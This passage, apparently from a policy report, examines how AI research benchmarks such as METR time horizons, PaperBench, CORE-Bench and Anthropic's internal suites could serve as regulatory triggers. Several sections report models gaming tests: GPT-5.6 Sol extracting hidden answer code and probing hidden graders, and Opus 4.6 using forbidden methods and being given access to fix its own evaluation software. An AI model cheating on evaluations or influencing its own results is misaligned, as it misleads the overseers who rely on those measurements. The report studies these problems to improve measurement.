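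The improvement did not hold for Opus 4.6. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the estimate literally and found it hard to tell different levels of capability apart in this range. The lower limit is about the same as METR's best estimate for Opus 4.5. The two models' intervals alone don't show that they are equally good, because both models attempted many of the same tasks, and an unusually easy or hard selection would shift both estimates in the same direction. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trusted the trend more than any single model's horizon.

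Whether a test can rule out that a model has reached a trigger depends on the upper limit of the interval around its estimated time horizon. If the trigger were 40 hours, or one working week, METR's data could not have ruled out that Opus 4.6 had reached it, because the interval extends well above 40 hours even though the best estimate is far below.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* called version 1.1 "nearly saturated" within weeks of its release. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's web page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has since carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

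This is a looser kind of saturation than a score of 100%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that Opus 4.6 was clearly better than earlier models, but that nobody could tell how much better. A regulator would have wanted to know whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical accident.

### Scoring a model that cheats

The following summer, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests used for grading. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any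 other public model it had run in the same scaffold.

METR finds attempts that involve cheating by searching the logs with software and by reading them. Several human reviewers then decide how to score the flagged attempts, normally marking cheating as failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also calculated the results under two other scoring rules.

| Model and scoring rule | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
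|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, original 170 tasks | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
| Opus 4.5, version 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Opus 4.6, version 1.1 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

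METR wanted to know how well the model could do the tasks honestly, and none of the three rules measures that. Counting cheating as failure ignores tasks that the model could have solved properly, while counting it as success gives credit for copying an answer. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the upper limit of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

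The model would fall below a 16-hour trigger under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two. The standard rule also creates an odd incentive, because a model that cheats more gets a lower horizon. Its developer could then avoid a duty that would apply to an equally capable but honest model. A better rule would treat a test with a high rate of cheating as inconclusive and require other evidence. Even this would need care, since METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

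Despite this uncertainty, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The time-horizon tasks contributed little to this conclusion, so expert judgement was needed. METR also cautioned against treating its work as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

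### What an hour stands for

A rule-maker would have to interpret even a precise time horizon before connecting it to a threshold, because METR times skilled contractors who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of repairs to METR's own software, contractors took five to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If the same ratio held across the collection, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and two and a half hours of work for someone who already knew the code. OpenAI's High threshold refers to the help of a mid-career engineer, who would presumably have this kind of knowledge.

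The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as novelty or an environment that changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

Results from OpenAI's own research suggest the difference is large. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A model with an 11-hour horizon would pass well over half of METR's tasks of either length. The figures are not strictly comparable, since OpenAI and METR estimate human time differently. Success at OpenAI also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the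 systems that run its models.

Results vary widely within METR's collection too. Lee's figures imply a horizon of about six hours for GPT-5.2, slightly longer than METR's estimate for Opus 4.5. On the seven RE-Bench tasks, however, GPT-5.2 passed 35% of attempts and Opus 4.5 passed 62%, according to Stanford's compilation. GPT-5.3-Codex, which METR added on the same day as Opus 4.6, passed only 25%. Some of the failed attempts may have involved cheating, which METR marks down. Still, a horizon estimated from software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks together could rank two models in the opposite order from their performance on research engineering, which is the ability that a trigger for automated AI research needs to track.

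Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem with reading the scale. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced log *t* with a flexible curve *f*(log *t*), shared by all the models, and estimated its shape from the results on the 228 tasks. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was little harder for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

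Their model predicted success on tasks not used for fitting slightly better than METR's approach did, with the largest gains for models whose horizons were between two and 15 minutes. The flat stretch is far below any level a trigger would now use, but nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond 30 hours, where the tasks end. If the curve flattens again there, a small improvement could raise a model's horizon from days to weeks, and a trigger set at a few weeks would give hardly any warning. If it steepens, models could stay below the trigger for much longer than the past trend suggests.

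Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly and, after rescaling the results, got almost exactly METR's published curve. They suggest that the curve may be a good measure of general ability at software tasks even where it is a poor measure of time. A regulator could use these ability scores, but they would be harder to understand than hours.

### The cost of longer tasks

The natural response to a shortage of long tasks is to make more, but much of the effort goes into human baselines. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of expert work. Kwa and colleagues used 2,529 hours in total for more than 800 baselines.

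The real number would probably be higher, because only a successful attempt gives a completion time. In the original study, 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. If the same proportion succeeded at 32-hour tasks, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, getting two completion times per task would require about 6,200 hours. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed elsewhere for skilled contributors, this would cost roughly $940,000, excluding the cost of designing the tasks and running the agents.

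Such an extension might not last long. METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach 32 hours in about six months. The forum post described earlier proposed halting OpenAI's development at a horizon of two months, or about 334 hours at METR's 167 working hours per month. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take 33,400 hours, or nearly 17 years of full-time work. Many people could work in parallel, but each person would still need two months to finish a task.

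METR has saved money by estimating some task times instead of measuring them. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks use an expert's estimate because measured times were missing or unusable. Among the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had measured times for only five. The times for these long tasks, which now matter most, are therefore mostly estimates, and a developer facing an expensive duty would have good grounds to dispute them.

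### METR's newer measures

METR has begun to use measures that do not need a pass mark. The Decoder describes one called the expenditure horizon, which compares how much an agent and a human would have to spend to achieve the same improvement. Agents are usually more cost-effective on small budgets and humans on large ones, and the expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two are equal. It measures in money the pattern that RE-Bench showed in hours.

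METR tried the expenditure-horizon measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews and an AI model's assessment, it estimated that people put in about 16 hours of work, or around $2,500, for every 1% gain in speed. Six AI models then tried to improve on a recent record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

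A stronger agent can raise this figure as long as the record can still be lowered. But the figure comes from one contest, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. If people actually spent $5,000 for each 1%, the same agents would look much more competitive.

In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a limited-budget version of the speedrun and exercises in judging conceptual arguments. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and said it was not checking compliance with any particular threshold in the company's policies. Evidence from inside companies has also become more important to METR's work. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes one example, an 11-week review of Anthropic's risk report.

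In November, METR published new time-horizon results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. They graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

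The evaluation-design task is closer to research than anything in RE-Bench, because the agent has to decide what is worth measuring. Scores also have plenty of room to rise, but because every model scored zero, the task can't distinguish between models any better than one on which they all get full marks. The zero scores can support the conclusion that models lack the ability, but they don't indicate how soon models might gain it. METR's staff also had to judge the results themselves, so a trigger based on this task would depend on whether developers and regulators accepted their judgment of what counts as useful.

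## PaperBench and CORE-Bench: replicating published papers

Research tasks taken from published papers are easier to grade than METR's evaluation-design exercise, because the papers state the results that a successful attempt should reach. PaperBench and CORE-Bench both use such tasks, and people describe both as tests of replication. In PaperBench, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and writes the code for its experiments from scratch, whereas in CORE-Bench, introduced earlier, it is given the original researchers' code, runs it, and answers questions about the output.

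A PaperBench task takes an expert at least several days. CORE-Bench tasks are much smaller, because the designers left out any code that takes longer than 45 minutes to run. In both suites, the agent neither chooses a research question nor checks whether a published claim holds up on new data.

### How PaperBench grades a replication

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers that a major machine-learning conference selected for special presentation in 2024. It excludes papers whose experiments needed several machines, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants, so it doesn't cover the large-scale training that frontier companies do.

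The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors. It must submit its code with a single script that runs all the experiments. The evaluators then run this script on a fresh machine, which lets them tell real output from numbers the agent typed in. The agent may browse the internet but not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Starace and colleagues searched the logs for banned web addresses and gave 10 of their 646 runs a score of zero.

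The researchers worked with an author of each paper to break the replication down into small requirements, so that they could give credit for partial attempts and grade each point more easily. The requirements form a tree, with the paper's main contributions near the top and narrow, checkable requirements at the bottom. Each of the lowest requirements gets a pass or a fail. Any requirement higher up gets the weighted average of those directly below it:

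*S* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ)

where *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are the scores below it and *w*₁ to *w*ₖ are weights for their importance. Suppose a contribution has three requirements: writing the code (weight 2), running it (weight 1) and getting the paper's result (weight 3). An agent that manages everything except the result scores 3/6, or 50%. The headline score is the average over the 20 papers.

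| Type of requirement | What the judge checks | Number in the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code appears to implement a step correctly | 3,674 |
| Execution | The script actually carried out a step | 4,076 |
| Result match | The output agrees with a result in the paper | 566 |

About 7% of the 8,316 requirements concern the results themselves, although their weights may give them a larger share of the score. A model could therefore have a high average score but do poorly on the part most people would call replication. A regulator would learn more if evaluators reported scores for the three types of requirement separately.

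Starace and colleagues accept that 20 papers is a small number but point out that PaperBench tests thousands of separate requirements. The number of requirements helps less than it might seem, because those within a paper depend on each other, and an agent that misunderstands the method will fail many of them at once.

Experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, does the grading. To test it, the researchers graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the verdicts. The judge's F1 score was 0.83. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of the judge's passes that the human graders also passed, with recall *R*, the share of the humans' passes that the judge also passed:

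*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The judge's plain accuracy was also 83%, so it disagreed with the human graders on about one requirement in six. The judge cost $66 per paper, compared with an estimated $1,200 for a human expert.

This error rate is tolerable when scores are low but a problem when they are near the top of the scale. If the judge were wrong equally often about met and unmet requirements, a perfect replication would score only about 83%.

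### From 21% to 93%

In the first PaperBench experiments, agents had up to 12 hours per paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, o1 scored 13.2%, and the four other models scored below 10%. Most of the models often stopped early, with a message that they had finished or could not go on. The researchers then removed the option to stop early and told the agents to work in small steps. This raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%, reversing their order.

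Eight people with machine-learning PhDs or studying for one attempted four of the papers for comparison. Each paper had three attempts, and after a week only the best one continued. On three papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. The model was ahead at first but barely improved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after 24 hours. Agents had levelled off similarly on RE-Bench.

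The 41.4% human baseline is a rough guide to human ability. Participants worked part-time and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, so the baseline includes some help from AI. It is also the best of three attempts, which favours the humans.

Reported PaperBench scores had passed 90% by August 2026, when Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max. The Qwen model card lists a score of 93.0 for the new model, compared with 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8 for Claude Fable 5, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 64.8 for the previous Qwen model, Qwen3.7-Max. Because the company is comparing its own model with competitors' models, these figures are weaker evidence than an independent evaluator's results would be.

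They do suggest that PaperBench no longer separates the leaders reliably. If a model's score varied from paper to paper with a standard deviation of ten points, the 95% margin on the difference between two models would be about six points:

1.96 × √(10²/20 + 10²/20) ≈ 6.2

The top three scores are only 4.2 points apart. Comparing the models paper by paper might narrow this margin, but the scores have little room left to rise. A score of 100% may not be achievable, since Starace and colleagues did not expect even the original authors' code to get full marks. The suite still clearly separates these models from Qwen3.7-Max.

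It is harder to tell how much of the rise reflects better research engineering, because the original code for almost all 20 papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought the models of early 2025 were probably too old to have learned from it, but warned that later ones might. Searching an agent's logs for banned web addresses can't reveal what the model remembers from training. OpenAI kept a held-out set of papers for internal use, and a much higher score on the public papers than on the held-out ones would suggest contamination.

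PaperBench scores also depend on the judge. A score of 93% would be impossible with the error pattern described above, so the 2026 grading must either have been more accurate or have made most of its mistakes in the agents' favour. Anyone basing a trigger on PaperBench would need to use the same judge and papers each time, and to check the judge's grading by hand again once scores were high.

A trigger based on PaperBench would also need to specify the version, because the same model could pass on one and fail on another. A cheaper variant called PaperBench Code-Dev grades only whether the code looks correct, without running it. o1 scored 43.4% on this variant and 24.4% on the full test, and its results on the two were only weakly correlated (0.48). *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a subset of Code-Dev and stopped its agents after an hour. The full test is expensive to run,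 at about $8,000 for one pass through the 20 papers with o1, plus $1,320 for grading.

### One model at 42% and 95%

CORE-Bench takes its tasks from projects on the Code Ocean website, which bundle a paper's code, data and software environment. The designers included only projects they could run successfully themselves. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this as a bias towards work that is already reproducible. In some fields, more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even with the original code and data.

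CORE-Bench has three levels of difficulty. At the easiest, the agent only has to find answers in existing output. At the middle level, it gets a command that runs the code. At the hardest, CORE-Bench Hard, it has to install the software and work out how to run everything. *CORE-Bench* (2024) reports that GPT-4o-mini scored 44%, 33% and 16% at these levels.

When CORE-Bench came out in September 2024, the best agent solved around 20% of the Hard tasks. In 2025, GPT-4.1 reached 33% and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 51% with CORE-Agent, the designers' own scaffold. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, scored only 42% with the same scaffold.

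About a week later, the maintainers of the leaderboard declared the suite solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had run Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and found mistakes in the grading. The new scaffold raised the score to 78%. The maintainers then accepted the agent's answers on eight tasks that the automatic grader had marked wrong, and removed one task because a dataset it needed was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%, leaving two failures.

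Opus 4.5's score rose without any change to the model. Switching scaffolds added about 36 points, and correcting the grading added about 18. A regulator with a trigger at 80% would have seen the same model go from well below the threshold to well above it from one week to the next. The maintainers had a similar rule, as they planned to open a private test set once an agent passed 80%. Under automatic grading alone, Opus 4.5 would have fallen just short of that threshold.

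It is unclear why some models did so much better with the Claude Code scaffold than with CORE-Agent. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weak models but held back strong ones. Opus 4.1, however, did about nine points worse with Claude Code.

Later results complicate the explanation. Nadgir and colleagues corrected the suite in 2026 and ran Opus 4.5 again with both scaffolds.

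| Opus 4.5 on | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 45 tasks, automatic grading | 42.2% | 77.8% | 35.6 points |
| Corrected suite of 39 tasks (v1.1) | 82.1% | 89.7% | 7.6 points |

On the corrected suite, the difference is only three tasks. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from how faulty tasks interacted with CORE-Agent, although settings also changed between the two experiments.

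GPT-5's results raise a more serious problem for tests meant to rule out a capability. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that it scored 26.7% on the original Hard tasks with the CORE-Agent scaffold. At the same reasoning setting, it scored 84.6% on the corrected suite with OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold. In 2025, a regulator could have taken the low score as good evidence that GPT-5 could not do this work. It seems more likely that the model already had most of the ability and the test failed to bring it out.

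### Faults that only strong agents expose

Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to search the agents' logs and then checked suspicious cases by hand. They found errors in 15 of the 45 Hard tasks: seven had faulty grading, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had the wrong answer recorded. In one task with faulty grading, the program's output gave a full decimal value and a figure showed it rounded, but the grader accepted only the rounded value.

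Another fault was not making clear which test dataset to use. Such mistakes usually lower scores, but the researchers also found 20 tasks with shortcuts, which raise them. One required the label of a blue line in a graph, which an agent could guess because plotting software assigns colours in a standard order. Another required a number that the agent could get by counting rows in a data file, without running the paper's analysis.

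Four tasks had both kinds of problem, so 31 of the 45 were affected. The researchers removed 16 of these and repaired the other 15, then added ten new tasks to make the 39-task version.

These problems stayed hidden for more than a year because weak agents rarely got far enough to hit them. One of the most common failures was getting stuck on conflicts between software versions. If an agent never produces an answer, no one can see that the grader would have rejected a correct one. Strong agents also found valid methods that the designers had not anticipated.

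Lawmakers can't fully check a benchmark suite before writing it into a rule, because the agents that would expose its faults don't exist yet. If the rule allows later corrections, someone will have to decide whether a task is broken just when the answer determines whether a developer faces new duties.

The suite remained easy after the shortcuts were removed. Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks, and the next best agents scored 97.4%. The high scores therefore reflected a real ability to reproduce results of this kind, not just the use of shortcuts.

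### Why the same model scored 51% and 95%

In the comparison described earlier, GPT-5.4 scored 44 points lower with CORE-Agent than with Codex CLI, yet Opus 4.6 got its perfect score with CORE-Agent. CORE-Agent had five hours per task and Codex CLI had 45 minutes, so a lack of time does not explain GPT-5.4's lower score.

The logs show that the scaffold changed how GPT-5.4 worked. With Codex CLI, the model almost never answered by looking at a graph, but with CORE-Agent it did so in 56% of runs. Reading a graph worked well after the code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code and used the graph instead.

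Across all the scaffolds, agents succeeded 95% of the time when they found the cause of a fault and repaired it, and 68% of the time when they abandoned the original program and wrote a new one. Codex CLI agents made direct repairs in 82% of cases and CORE-Agent agents in 49%. Agents may rewrite code more often on harder problems, so the comparison does not prove that rewriting caused the lower success rate. But the pattern was similar on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches.

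Agents can fail for mundane reasons. One task required the agent to find which group in a heart study had the highest median on a certain measure. With CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 searched too few folders and missed the program it needed to run, which was one level down. It then took an answer from an unrelated document. With Codex CLI, the same model found the program, corrected its file paths and ran it.

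GPT-5.4 failed some tasks with CORE-Agent, but it solved each of them with at least one other scaffold. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and a third scaffold, OpenCode, but on 12 of the 39 tasks it succeeded with only one of the two. Picking the best scaffold for each task after seeing the results would have given both models a score of 100%.

That figure overstates what one agent would achieve, because nobody can choose with hindsight. It is still relevant to a rule-out test, which must show that a model can't do the work under any reasonable setup. A regulator could require developers to test several scaffolds and count a task as one the model can do if any of them solves it reliably. Developers would then have no reason to report results from only a weak scaffold, though they would have to run more tests.

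Scores can also depend on the version of a scaffold, so naming the scaffold is not enough. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with one version of Codex CLI than with a later one, in which the agent stopped after fewer steps. An ordinary software update could therefore move a model across a trigger's threshold.

### Nineteen papers from other fields

Developers adjust their agents in response to failures on public benchmarks, so high scores may partly reflect familiarity with a particular benchmark. To check this, Nadgir and colleagues built a second set of 19 tasks: ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. They called it CORE-Bench OOD, for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the data or tasks used to develop a system.

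Twelve Codex CLI agents scored between 84% and 100% on the 19 tasks. GPT-5.2 at medium effort and GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting solved all 19, while GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 17. The results show that skill at replicating papers carries over to other fields. They can't be used to rank the agents, because with so few tasks the lowest score, 16 out of 19, is not significantly different from a perfect one.

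The new set probably makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. After a first round of corrections left 24 tasks, the researchers examined the ones that these agents got wrong, removed five as faulty and changed the grading of another. Removing faulty tasks is reasonable, but checking failed tasks more closely than passed ones tends to raise scores.

The type of work also stayed the same. An agent that can run both an engineer's code and a sociologist's is broadly skilled at computational reproduction, but it has not shown that it can write the code from a description, as PaperBench requires, or design the study.

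### A randomised trial with people

Nadgir and colleagues also measured how much an agent helps a person reproduce a result. They chose ten award-winning machine-learning papers and ten social-science papers, and selected one result from each to reproduce. Five people with master's degrees in data science each attempted ten papers, five by hand and five with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. The researchers randomly assigned who did which paper and whether they had the agent. Each of the 50 sessions could last up to three hours.

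Some papers are harder than others, and some people work faster. The researchers allowed for both by fitting the equation

log(duration) = *α* + *βM* + *γ* + *δ* + *ε*

where *M* is 1 for a session without the agent and 0 for one with it, *γ* is an adjustment for the paper, *δ* is an adjustment for the person, and *ε* is the remaining error. They estimated *β* at 0.7485. Since *e*^0.7485 is about 2.11, working by hand took a little more than twice as long.

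The estimate is quite uncertain because only five people took part. The standard error of 0.0919, with 3.7 degrees of freedom, implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The true speed-up was probably larger than the estimate, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit the time limit and none of the assisted ones did.

Results matched the published ones, exactly or within a set tolerance, in 18 of 25 assisted sessions, compared with 15 manual sessions. In 19 of the assisted sessions, the agent did everything after a person had started it. People stepped in, for example, when an agent ran the wrong sample of the data. In one session, the agent worked out that training all the models for a paper would take more than ten days and stopped to ask for guidance. The agent and the researcher then used models that the authors had already trained.

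The participants were also study authors and knew when they were using an agent, so their expectations may have affected how they worked. The papers were probably easier to reproduce than average, since many had won awards and all had available code. The trial did not measure how well people understood a paper afterwards, though better understanding may be one reason to reproduce a paper by hand.

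### Cost, reliability and speed-up as triggers

Nadgir and colleagues conclude that researchers are too quick to retire a benchmark when accuracy saturates. They make a good case for someone choosing an agent. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. A warning trigger is more demanding, because it needs a measure that keeps changing as agents get better at automating research, and that developers can't easily alter for other reasons.

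Cost satisfies the first condition better than accuracy does. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a run in which Opus 4.1 solved 51% of the tasks for $412, or about $18 per solved task. Opus 4.5 solved 78% before manual correction for $87, or about $2.50 per solved task. Falling costs matter because a company could run many more agents on the same budget.

But a developer sets its own prices, and could cross a cost trigger by offering a discount or avoid one by charging more. The leaderboard's figures also leave out caching discounts, which companies give on text the model has already processed. Counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, would remove the effect of prices, but small and large models would still be difficult to compare because they use different amounts of computing per token. A regulator with access to a developer's records could instead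 measure the computing used per solved task, though this would not show whether agents can do more original research than reproducing results.

Reliability adds less than it first appears to. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each and found that the more accurate ones also gave more consistent results. Some of this is simple arithmetic. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, two independent attempts have the same outcome with probability

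*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

At the average pass rate of 93%, this is about 87%, and differences in difficulty between tasks can only raise it. Consistency has to approach 100% as accuracy does, so it saturates too, although requiring an agent to succeed several times in a row would delay saturation a little.

The agents were far worse at judging their own work than at doing it. Their average stated confidence was 32%, although they were right 93% of the time, and their confidence did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agents could still improve a lot on this measure, and it matters for automation because people could check less of an agent's work if its stated confidence reliably identified failures. But a developer might improve the stated confidence with a small change in training or prompting, without making the agent better at research. A saturated suite also leaves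 few wrong answers to detect.

Human speed-up comes closest to what the thresholds describe. OpenAI's High level, for example, refers to the help a model gives researchers. Speed-up has no fixed maximum, so it could distinguish an agent that makes people ten times faster from one that makes them twice as fast, even if both solved every task. In the trial, however, most of the assisted time was the agent's working time. If a person can do something else during that time, halving the length of a session saves more than half the labour. A trigger would have to specify whether it counts elapsed time or hours of human attention.

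It would also have to cover more than one kind of work. If a task takes up a share *f* of a researcher's time and an agent makes it *s* times faster, the researcher's overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Suppose reproducing other people's results takes 10% of a researcher's time. Making that work 2.11 times faster would speed up the whole job by less than 6%. Even if reproduction took no time at all, the gain would be only 11%. A trial that measured speed-up across a representative mix of research tasks would be much more informative, but its designers would have to decide which tasks make up a researcher's job.

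The trial would also have to be larger. The interval for the speed-up in this one was 1.6 to 2.8, which is too wide to settle whether agents had passed a trigger set at two. Most of the uncertainty comes from having so few participants, so adding people would help more than adding papers. Each new round would need skilled people willing to do half of the work without AI.

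## Anthropic's automated research threshold

Anthropic now defines its threshold for automated AI research partly by how much AI speeds up research, which a developer can study by observing its own staff. Until 2026, the threshold described a job that AI would have to be able to do, and Anthropic tested for it with a private suite of research tasks. Its models became too capable for the suite between November 2025 and February 2026, and Anthropic replaced it with a survey of 16 employees. Within months, it also rewrote the threshold.

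### The entry-level researcher

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the policy's AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level ...". Anthropic warned in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 against confusing this with the ability to do most of an entry-level researcher's short tasks. It had explained the difference in its *System Card* (2025) for the previous model, Opus 4.5. A junior researcher can investigate a problem, work with colleagues and keep a project on course for weeks, all of which Anthropic believed Opus 4.5 would struggle to do.

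Anthropic set a checkpoint below AI R&D-4 for models that could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. A higher threshold, AI R&D-5, was for models that could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power.

Anthropic required AI Safety Level 3 security for a model at AI R&D-4. It also had to write an argument that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 already had Level 3 security, so a finding that either model had reached AI R&D-4 would have added only the requirement for a written argument.

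### Cut-offs in expert hours

Anthropic's main suite had six kinds of task. In the kernel task, the agent had to speed up a kernel, the low-level code that carries out a calculation on a processor. In four others, it had to speed up the training of a small language model, forecast a time series, train a four-legged robot to move, or write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language from its specification. In the sixth, it had to build a scaffold to help a much weaker model, Claude Haiku 3, do better at a text-based task.

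For each task, Anthropic estimated how long a human expert would need to reach certain scores. Opus 4.5 only just reached the cut-offs in November 2025. The table gives the scores of Opus 4.6 and three later models, taken from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026.

| Task and measure | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Cut-off and expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
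| Kernel: best speed-up, standard scaffold | 190× | 372× | 431× | 449× | 200× (8 hours), 300× (40 hours) |
| Language-model training: average speed-up | 34× | 51× | 70× | 69× | 4× (4 to 8 hours) |
| Language-model training, harder variant | Not reported | Not reported | 8.4× | 14.2× | 4× (4 to 8 hours) |
| Robot control: highest score | 21.0 | 24.7 | 29.6 | 31.3 | 12 (4 hours) |
| Time-series forecasting, hard variant: error (lower is better) | 5.86 | 4.78 | 4.51 | 5.68 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
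| Compiler: complex tests passed | 65.8% | 70.4% | 85.3% | 80.9% | 90% (40 hours) |

Opus 5 missed the forecasting and compiler cut-offs, each equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. It passed all the cut-offs equivalent to eight hours or less. The suite's longest tasks could therefore still distinguish some differences in ability, although 40 hours is much less than the weeks of independent work that Anthropic associated with the job.

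The forecasting results show how unstable a single cut-off can be. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 passed it, but the newer Opus 5 failed. A trigger that depended on this task would therefore have missed Opus 5, which is among Anthropic's most capable models according to the company's other evidence.

Opus 4.6's performance on the kernel task depended heavily on the scaffold. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about an hour to make the code four times as fast, eight hours to make it 200 times as fast, and 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times as fast with the standard scaffold, just short of the eight-hour mark, and 427 times as fast with an experimental scaffold, far beyond the 40-hour mark. Anthropic concluded that its existing tools were partly holding back the model's performance.

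The conversion of speed-ups into hours of human work also stops at 300, although the speed-up itself has no fixed maximum. Opus 5 produced faster code than Mythos 5, but Anthropic has not estimated how long an expert would need to match either of them.

Anthropic ran each task 30 times and usually reported the best result. This suits a test meant to rule out a capability, but the best result is a poor measure of reliability. On a medium version of the forecasting task, for example, Opus 4.6 beat the human score in only one trial.

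Opus 4.6 also repeatedly used forbidden methods in two parts of a kernel evaluation. Anthropic found this by having Claude compare results across models. The company had also used Opus 4.6 to repair the software evaluating it, because staff were short of time. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own results, but did not believe Opus 4.6 posed a significant risk of this.

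A second suite consisted of scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects and exercises from its training materials for alignment researchers. Anthropic set a cut-off of 0.6 on a weighted average of the scores. It could be confident that a model below the cut-off was not at AI R&D-4, and it said only that higher scores would need closer scrutiny. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124, so the suite could no longer be used to rule out AI R&D-4.

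Opus 4.6 failed the test for the lower checkpoint, solving an average of 21.24 out of 45 difficult software problems when it needed more than 22.5. Anthropic had already met the checkpoint's security requirement, so the failure had no practical effect. But if models had been required to pass the tests in order, Opus 4.6 would have stopped at the first one despite passing most of the harder ones.

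### A harder version of the training task

The original training task could no longer distinguish between Anthropic's leading models. Mythos 5 made the code about 70 times as fast and Opus 5 about 69 times. Anthropic therefore created a version that uses a neutral prompt and starts from code an expert has already optimised. Mythos 5 sped up that code by a factor of 8.4, and Opus 5 by a factor of 14.2.

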